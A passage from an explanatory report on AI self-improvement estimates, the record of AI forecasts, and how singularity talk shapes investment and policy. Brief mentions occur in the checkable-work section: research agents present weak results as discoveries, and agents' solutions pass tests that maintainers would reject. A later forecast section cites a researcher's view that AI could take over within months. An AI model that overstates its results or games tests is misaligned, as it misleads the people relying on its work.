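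Their rough estimate of the actual figure, based on engineers' reports, is 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, which everyone at the company would notice. But the work gets about four times as hard over the same ten points, so progress would slow down unless the company also kept hiring people and buying chips. AI companies have been doing both. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading ones doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025. METR's doubling therefore doesn't by itself contradict the 9%.

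The threshold is also uncertain. It depends partly on how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues would like to calculate this return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but published estimates of the growth in efficiency disagree widely. Some researchers think the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, and others think it falls to a tenth, which is about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. If the return on research were twice what Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. They also found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that do research.

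The 9% is also an average over a period in which the figure was probably rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Lifland and colleagues also infer a rise from METR's assessment, which came out seven weeks later, because progress could have sped up so much only if each recent point on the index helped researchers more than earlier points did. A loop that was too weak on average could therefore already be strong enough to sustain acceleration, or could soon become strong enough.

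### Why another estimate is so much lower

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) but reaches a much more skeptical conclusion. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 divided by 9). If Naam's threshold were also 15%, his conclusion would mean that each extra point makes research only 1.5% to 3% more productive.

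The two estimates can differ so much because the strength of the loop is a product of three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much effort a more capable model adds, and how much more capable a model becomes when its algorithms improve. If each quantity is 1.5 times smaller than Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the loop is 3.4 times weaker and would need to be more than five times stronger.

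Naam's reasons for a low estimate mostly concern results and costs rather than engineers' accounts of their own work. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive numbers about AI translate into much smaller gains in progress, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. He reads data from OpenAI as evidence that the loop is weak. The underlying idea is sensible, because if a company uses far more AI in its research and spends far more on chips than it did a year ago, but its models improve at the same rate, then most of the extra help is going into overcoming the growing difficulty of the research.

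That argument needs the rate of improvement to be steady, and Naam, writing in September, saw no signs of acceleration. METR's estimate of 1.9 makes this premise much weaker, though it would hold up fairly well if the true figure were nearer 1.1. Naam allows that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he asks for better data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might change his mind, so he mostly has to decide how far to trust METR's assessment.

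### Checkable and open-ended work

Most of these measurements come from tasks whose results are easy to check. Researchers can compare benchmark answers with an answer key and time training code to see whether it runs faster. AI's most celebrated successes in the autumn of 2026 also came on tasks like these. OpenAI's mathematical papers addressed problems that other people had already stated, and mathematicians share standards for what counts as a proof.

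The agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to work on questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers did much worse, although they had no trouble with the engineering. A typical conference paper is far easier to write than a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, but no automatic test marked the agents wrong when they presented weak results as discoveries. In mathematics, an argument with a hole in it fails, and a system can try again.

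The same problem appears within software. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding about a well-known set of programming tasks with automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed the tests. The tests check whether a program works, but maintainers also care about things the tests don't cover.

In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. Counting discoveries has an advantage over surveys because it measures what research produces rather than how researchers feel about their tools. The series on algorithms is the most relevant to self-improvement, since better algorithms can be used directly in the next model. But public records leave out whatever AI companies keep secret, which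 probably includes their best methods. A simple count also gives a minor lemma the same weight as a major theorem. It would show a great leap in mathematics from OpenAI's October release alone, and a mathematician would still have to judge how much of that release mattered.

People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply, as Patel does, that checkable work is enough. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reasons similarly and thinks progress could keep compounding even if Claude never develops good judgment about what to study. METR's findings give this some support. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although its analysis of bottlenecks isn't public.

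Skeptics can cite another METR finding, that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which companies can evaluate only through expensive experiments.

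Both sides can accept METR's doubling because the index consists largely of checkable tasks, on which nearly everyone expected fast progress. A more informative figure would be AI's share of the technical advances behind each new model, which Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish. Skeptics would lose one of their best arguments if AI began to supply new model designs as well as faster code. If it supplied only faster code, people who expect an intelligence explosion would have to explain why those gains won't run out.

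## What forecasters and researchers have predicted, and how they fared

In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects dated forecasts, lists his alongside others from the same period. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected machines to be capable of any human work by 1985. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected "humanlike abilities" by around 2010. The site leaves out forecasts that came true, so we can't use it to work out how often AI forecasters are wrong.

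Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the singularity, by which he meant a period of very deep technological change, in 2045. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

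Skeptics have made testable predictions too. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent success in mathematics, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy." In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a 2025 forum post, a skeptic predicted that people would broadly acknowledge by 2027 that language models were reaching a plateau. Many AI researchers who weren't skeptics also expected slow progress. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined forecast of researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI even odds of being able to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem by about 2050.

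| Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 1985 | Failed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988: computers with humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence itself | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level machine intelligence | 2029 | Open, met in part |
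| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity | 2045 | Open |
| AI researchers, 2023: even odds of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem | About 2050 | Far too late: it happened in 2026 |
| Marcus: Schmidt's forecast about mathematics is fantasy | None | Failed |
| Forum skeptic, 2025: broad agreement that language models have reached a plateau | 2027 | Open, but looks wrong |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: the world looks much as it did in 2025 | 2027 | Open |

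Kurzweil's first date counts as partly met because AI systems now do mathematics and programming at a level few people can match, though they still fail at some ordinary jobs.

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was 29 years too early. The researchers of 2023 were about 24 years too late in their forecast for the Millennium problem. They gave a date with even odds, which allows for an earlier result, but AI solved the problem in about a ninth of the expected time, which suggests that they badly misjudged it.

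### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 researchers, about 15%, took part. About 300 of them read a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent put the chance that the argument was "broadly correct" at 41–60%. The median was in the same range in 2016 and 2022.

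The question is conditional on AI already doing nearly all research, so an answer of 50% doesn't mean a 50% chance of an explosion by any particular date. Other respondents estimated the chance of explosive technological progress after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. The typical researcher therefore took the argument seriously but expected the effects to take more than a few years.

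The dates in Grace and colleagues' survey depended heavily on the wording of the questions. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of machines surpassing people at every task was 17 years away when respondents had to name the year, and 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years. Averaging the two versions gave 2047. A similar question about every occupation gave 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much, and they warn that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting.

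They also asked respondents to name one of the last occupations machines would take over. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

Researchers in more recent surveys have not corrected this pessimism about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers predicted that a famous open problem would be solved in about 2054, four years later than the date their colleagues had given the year before.

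Two other surveys asked researchers about the pace of AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of those questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show how many researchers changed their minds.

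*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concludes "our survey suggests not." In Grace and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These findings are compatible because people can give a danger a substantial probability when asked about it and still name something else as their main worry.

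### Eighteen months of scored forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey that makes it easier to check experts' forecasts against events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey, which collects numerical forecasts from computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared many of its forecasts with what happened.

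Most of these forecasts were too low. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, while AI experts did somewhat better.

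According to Todd, AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record for prominent forecasters, with only one of five settled forecasts coming true. The failures include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by then.

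The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger grades each forecast as a hit or a miss, while Todd also considers how late it was. Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's own code, so Amodei's forecast was much closer to the truth than Musk's. The Ledger also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. So far, predictions of slow effects on society have been much more accurate than predictions of slow progress in the models.

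### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains so many numbers. *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes its central claim, that AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. These claims are compatible because the many years after 2027 can have a larger total probability even if each is less likely than 2027.

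*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions with what happened. Overall, the quantities it graded had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was well behind. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%.

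Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the overall figure by grouping similar predictions before averaging. Counting every prediction separately would have given a mean of 0.75, though they consider that a worse guide. They assessed their own work, but published the full list so that others could check it. They raised their estimate to about 0.75 in July, and in August the AI Futures Project put it between 0.7 and 0.9.

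The most important quantity for an intelligence explosion is how much AI speeds up AI research. In February it was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November they thought it was five months ahead. AI improved a great deal in those nine months, but part of the change in their assessment probably reflects how hard the speedup is to measure.

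### Forecasts in late 2026

The *AI 2027* team's dates have moved back and forth. A few months after the scenario came out, one member told a forum skeptic that they all agreed timelines were "longer than 2027." At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate coding by 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date to mid-2028, and the August update changed little.

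Then METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues all said they now expected AI to overtake the best human team at AI research in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents had together given a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, a similar but broader milestone.

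Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their new dates, including extrapolating trends in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does and in how much faster its employees think AI makes them. Most of the results fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes the new mood among experts. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that many skeptics remain.

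Two of DeepMind's founders also expect major milestones soon. According to *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026), Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", a less demanding milestone, before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, 2026). Neither forecast implies superintelligence this decade.

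Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, one of the boldest forecasts, is nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the prediction in testable terms and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but criticizes it for not naming intermediate steps that people could have checked.

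### Declarations that it has begun

Some AI leaders say the singularity has already started. Klainerman quotes Musk, who said in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity," and Altman, who wrote that June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 Altman said the singularity had arrived. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) put that claim to two South African experts, who agreed on the test for a singularity but disagreed about whether it had been met.

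If "takeoff" means only that AI helps to build better AI, Altman was right in 2025, but that claim is so weak that almost no evidence could count against it.

If he meant self-sustaining acceleration, the claim is much stronger and easier to test. The claim would look wrong if AI improved at a steady or falling rate over the next few years while companies kept adding researchers and chips. METR's data give some reason to think he spoke too early in June 2025, because the faster pace METR found at Anthropic began in about October. That evidence is weak, since OpenAI may have sped up sooner.

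An event horizon is also a point of no return. To test whether AI development has passed one, people would have to try to stop it, and a long pause that companies and governments kept to would refute the claim. Altman could use the image as an excuse if life seems normal, because someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing its horizon.

In Vinge's sense, the singularity is the point after which people can no longer foresee what comes next, so the forecasting record is evidence of whether it has happened. If predictions made a year or two ahead keep turning out roughly right, it has not happened. So far the evidence is mixed. Almost everyone failed to predict the progress in mathematics, but most forecasters were right about growth and jobs.

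### What a good record is worth

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about world affairs, but their skill helped them little in predicting AI benchmark scores, even though those scores follow trends. We therefore can't assume that people who predict benchmark scores well can also predict an intelligence explosion, which nobody has seen.

The long-run record is no more reliable as a guide. In 2023 a skeptic could cite more than sixty years of overconfident predictions about AI and would still have been badly wrong about the next three years. The opposite claim, that AI forecasts are always too cautious, now rests on a much shorter record.

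A good record also may not distinguish forecasters who expect a runaway from those who don't. In the simple equation for self-improvement, a loop that will speed up and one that will fade can look almost alike for several years, so forecasters on both sides could score very well during that time.

A good forecasting record counts for more on the earlier steps toward a singularity. If someone correctly predicted how fast AI would learn to write software, their forecast of when AI will do most AI research deserves extra weight, because it extends a trend they have already understood. But nobody has a record of predicting whether the resulting gains will outpace the growing difficulty of further improvements.

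The AI Futures Project has come closest to such a test. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The group now believes this happened. Because the model underestimated the speedup, its error does little to support skeptics, but it is also a reason not to put too much trust in the group's new dates. Those dates are at least specific enough to test. If the leading AI companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed the companies down, that will count heavily against the forecast.

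## How talk of a singularity changes what gets built

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about technology can affect its own accuracy, because some of the people who hear it can help make it come true. If investors believe that machines will soon design better machines, they may pay for the chips and researchers that the work requires. Sociologists call a statement *performative* when it helps bring about what it describes.

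In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a healthy bank that fails because depositors hear a rumor that it is in trouble and withdraw their money. Belief alone can't make a machine work, however, so a prediction about technology can fulfill itself only by changing what people do in laboratories and factories.

### From promise to requirement

In 1998 the Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how this happens. Their account has roughly five steps:

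1. Somebody announces a promising technology, which at this stage is little more than words.
2. The promise attracts scientists, companies and funding bodies, who put in money, time and parts of their careers.
3. To decide what to contribute, they have to work out more exactly what the technology should do, and these expectations become a research agenda.
4. Rivals notice the activity, take it as evidence that the technology matters, and join in because they don't dare fall behind.
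5. Funders and managers now expect results. The original hope has become a requirement, and anyone who misses a target has to explain why.

One case study covered membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases. Engineers at conferences wanted to know what Shell was planning and what the Japanese were funding. One interviewee took the study itself as a sign that membranes were important, since a university had sent someone to write their history.

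In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) used the worldwide race for high-definition television to illustrate the general promise of technology. The race also shows that a requirement can lead people to invest in the wrong technology. European governments and companies spent heavily on a partly analog system, then gave it up in 1993 when digital television looked better.

Schulz-Schaeffer (2012), in *Scenarios as Patterns of Orientation in Technology Development and Technology Assessment*, reviews the evidence that visions shape technology. He finds little doubt that they attract people and money to a field, but it is much less clear that they guide the research once it has started. Some historical studies concluded that they do. He suspects this conclusion comes from hindsight, because a historian who starts from a successful technology can usually find an old vision that resembles it.

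### Moore's law as a shared target

Van Lente and Rip also applied their theory to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to Disco and van der Meulen's (2009) summary of the argument, laboratories planned their work around the law and worked harder when they were about to miss the predicted value. Firms used it to decide whether to develop products, such as compact disc players, that needed future chips, and governments offered subsidies to companies in danger of falling behind.

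A shared schedule is useful in an industry whose companies depend on one another. A company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment has to know years ahead what its customers will want, and the customers have to know what equipment they'll be able to buy. If they all plan for the same date, each has a good reason to meet it.

Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore himself as saying that for a long time he couldn't utter the term "Moore's law." He relaxed once it had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry." The same Bits&Chips article describes how the engineer Carver Mead took Moore's latest plots to companies, universities and the military, and became a sort of evangelist for them.

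Mollick (2006) shows that Moore's law looks like a single accurate prediction partly because people kept revising it. In 1965 Moore expected the number of components on the cheapest chip to double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he predicted that doubling would slow to about once every two years, starting around 1980, because he expected a new kind of memory chip to use space so efficiently that clever design could add little more. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disrupted it, so growth slowed almost at once to the rate he had predicted, but not for the reason he had given.

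In 1975, at least, Moore adjusted his law to fit the industry, which he would not have needed to do if the industry had simply been following his prediction. The case for a self-fulfilling prophecy is stronger for later decades, when chip makers had formal roadmaps and worried about foreign competitors. Bloom and colleagues measured a steep rise in the number of researchers behind each doubling, which fits this explanation because people were evidently willing to work harder and harder to stay on schedule.

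But better chips were also extremely profitable, so companies might have made the same effort without Moore's Law. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* credits both market incentives and the expectation that engineers felt they had to meet. Release dates could help separate the two. If companies were following a shared schedule, they should have released new chips close to the expected dates, even when a different date would have earned them more.

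Unlike the singularity, Moore's law also gives engineers a number and a date. Schulz-Schaeffer uses it as an example of incremental innovation, in which people extend an existing technology and can plan the next steps in detail. Visions of radically new technology are usually too vague for that. For example, "superintelligence" is not a specification that engineers can design a chip to meet. OpenAI's aim of having a full automated researcher by March 2028 is much closer to Moore's law, because managers can divide it into smaller tasks and notice when they are late.

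Belief in a singularity can bring more researchers and computing power to a self-improvement loop, but it can't do much about how quickly ideas get harder to find. A company that keeps raising money could therefore make accelerating progress for years without the acceleration being self-sustaining, because it would still depend on growing inputs. Someone who saw only the improving models couldn't tell whether the acceleration was self-sustaining.

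### Visions that many people share

A promise can spread beyond one industry. In a 2009 study, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim wrote about *sociotechnical imaginaries*, which Jasanoff defined in 2015 as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology. The 2009 study compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, whose governments had different ideas of what the technology was for. American officials presented the state as a responsible regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way to develop the nation.

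The singularity only partly fits this definition. Many people who expect it think it would be a disaster, and no large public has adopted it as a goal. It is closer to what the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner calls a vanguard vision, held by a small group that hopes to win over everyone else.

In *Sociotechnical Fictions*, Belsunces uses the title as a broader term for imagined things that people in science and technology treat as real, or soon to be real, without recognizing them as fiction. These fictions make an unfinished technology exciting and easy to understand, and they suggest what people should do about it. His examples include the metaverse and Theranos, a company that raised large sums for a blood-testing machine that didn't work. He points out that scientific hypotheses are also partly fictional, since people have to imagine them before testing them.

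The term "sociotechnical fiction" is therefore less critical than it sounds. If a good hypothesis and Theranos's machine both contain fiction, the term describes how people use something and leaves open whether it will work.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), by the same researcher, applies the idea to AI. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" is about the transformation of civilization at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the prediction and investors can stay excited for many years. He considers AGI the largest sociotechnical fiction of our time.

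This describes some promises well and others badly. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that in 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Legg now gives a minimal form of AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. His date has hardly changed in fifteen years, and people will soon be able to check it.

### The first investors

The Singularity Summit was a conference run by the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in August 2010, when they were starting DeepMind and had nothing to sell. Hassabis wanted to meet Thiel, and got him interested by talking about chess at a reception at Thiel's house. The founders then got a chance to pitch their company. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz reports that Thiel's firm supplied most of DeepMind's first £2 million.

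The evidence that talk of a singularity helped DeepMind get funded is fairly good. The money came before any results, and the founders met the investor through an event devoted to the singularity. Without the summit, Hassabis might still have found another backer, since he had already run a video-game company. By the time Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's software had learned to play Atari games, so Google could judge the company on a demonstration as well as a promise.

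In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The credit was unwelcome to Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning that AGI could kill everyone.

Altman helped start OpenAI, so he is a good witness to why it exists, but he was writing years later, in a casual post that partly teased a critic. An email he sent to Musk in May 2015, later released in a lawsuit, is better evidence because he wrote it while the decision was still open. He had been wondering whether people could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December.

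This is almost exactly van Lente and Rip's fourth step. Altman treated AI as inevitable and a rival as already ahead, and concluded that he had to join in. Fear of the technology contributed to his decision as much as hope did.

Singularity University is much weaker evidence that talk of a singularity changes what gets built. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008, and it held courses for executives and entrepreneurs at a NASA research center in California. It took over the Singularity Summit in 2012. People paid to hear about exponential technology, and some students went on to found companies. But its students were already interested in the subject, and nobody has shown that they built anything they wouldn't have built otherwise.

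### Essays for investors and officials

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible," expected automated AI research to bring superintelligence soon afterward, and argued that the American government would end up running the project. He then started an investment fund with the same name. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who told Stripe's investors two years later that the singularity had begun. The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025.

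The essays plausibly helped Aschenbrenner raise this money, because they were his main public record as an investor. Their effect on AI itself is harder to find. A company receives nothing when a fund buys its shares from another investor, and the sum is tiny next to what the largest technology companies spend on data centers.

*AI 2027* reached the US government within weeks of publication. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on regardless.

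Vance has said he read *AI 2027*, but there is no record of it affecting policy. His answer also shows how little control writers have over the lesson people take from a story. In one ending, the race with China leads to human extinction, yet a reader who already feared China could see the story as another reason to keep racing.

In the months before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which includes figures on how much code Claude writes. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product improves itself. That benefit is a motive, but it doesn't show that the publication raised the share price or brought in money. Investors could also look at Anthropic's revenue, which was growing very quickly.

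Some of the company's behavior is evidence against the idea that it was simply promoting a story. It warned that its figures on code overstated the real gain, and it gave its central estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research only in a private document. A company that wanted only to impress investors would probably have published that estimate. Of the cases, this one is the weakest evidence that a narrative changed anything, although figures that would settle the matter may exist, such as what investors were willing to pay before and after the publication.

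### How two chief executives write about the future

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays that people at AI companies, and many outside them, read in the autumn of 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* has about a thousand words. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the following month, has about ten times as many. The two men run rival companies and write very differently, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays:

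- The author distances himself from prophets and hype, then makes enormous predictions.
- He presents AI as the next stage of human history, so that decisions by particular companies look like the course of nature.
- He admits that there are risks, but the admission doesn't change the conclusion.
- He describes a future that people can reach only with the help of companies like his, while hardly mentioning his own.

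The second move appears clearly in Altman's essay, which goes from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" in two sentences and sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked." Barkett argues that we would expect the leaders of competing firms to tell different stories, so the similarity between their stories probably comes from the position they share.

Barkett's finding about the first move is less convincing. He counts Amodei's warning against grandiosity as part of the technique, but without the warning a critic could have called Amodei grandiose. Almost any essay with large predictions would fit one description or the other. Amodei's caution is also more substantive than Barkett allows. He rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within seconds or days, and he lists things that would slow it down, including the speed of physical experiments and people's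 willingness to change. He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which is a huge claim but well short of a singularity in the strongest sense.

Barkett considers the simpler explanation that both men were reassuring investors and regulators. He accepts this as partly true, and adds that such essays also help create the role of a trusted guide to humanity's future. He acknowledges that he has no evidence about how readers responded, so the comparison shows what the two executives were trying to do but not whether they succeeded.

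### Governments and their rival stories

Governments have more power than essayists to make a vision real because they can fund it. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) studied the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany from 2016 to 2020. All four countries presented AI as unstoppable, international competition as a reason to act, and national leadership as the answer, but they differed in the society they hoped AI would bring. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such a plan becomes hard to abandon once a government has committed money and built institutions around it, an effect they call performative lock-in.

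These documents date from before ChatGPT, so commercial success on today's scale can't explain them. But AI had already produced one spectacular result when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. It beat the top-ranked Chinese player in May 2017, two months before China published its plan.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three stories that compete for the attention of policymakers, using one text for each:

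| Text | What AI will bring | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Probably human extinction | Agree internationally on an "off switch" |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Abundance | Leave builders and markets free |
| The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | More inequality, unless people resist | Give affected communities control, including the right to refuse |

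Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt one particular remedy. This stretches the word, since anyone who gives a conditional warning, such as "the bridge will collapse unless we close it", must believe that people have a choice. Andreessen's text is closest to real determinism, because he expects markets and technology to produce progress if everyone leaves them alone.

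Oldenburg and Papyshev also find traces of these stories about AI in policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which treated the scale of training as a sign of danger. In 2025 President Trump issued an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The technology had not changed much between the administrations, so something other than technical results must explain at least part of the shift. It could be a different story about AI, but it could equally be lobbying or a general dislike of regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge they can't explain how the ideas reach policymakers.

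### When results and profits come first

Another explanation is that AI attracted money because it worked, and talk of a singularity followed the investment. Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion in annual revenue. An investor who had never heard of the singularity would have had good reasons to buy shares in either company. Even Belsunces Gonçalves grants that OpenAI's research on larger models, and then ChatGPT's success, made the vision of AGI more believable.

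Funding can also shape what researchers promise. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019. They worried that hype would harm their research by raising hopes and fears they couldn't fulfill. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding, and some tailored their proposals to whatever the government was currently supporting. Galanos also reviewed the field's history and found that funders had repeatedly pushed researchers away from thinking machines and toward practical tools for industry and the military.

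The order of events gives some support to both explanations. Thiel backed DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, when neither had anything to sell. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when the lab's revenue was negligible. Profits can't explain these decisions, though general improvement in machine learning might explain the later two. But almost all the money arrived after 2022, when there were products that people wanted.

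A better test would compare cases with only one of the two causes. Nanotechnology had a grand story without the results. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, and his vision helped make the field famous. The American government began spending heavily on nanotechnology in the early 2000s, but nearly all the money went to chemistry and materials science that already worked, rather than to Drexler's machines. This agrees with Schulz-Schaeffer's conclusion that a vision can get a field funded without steering the research.

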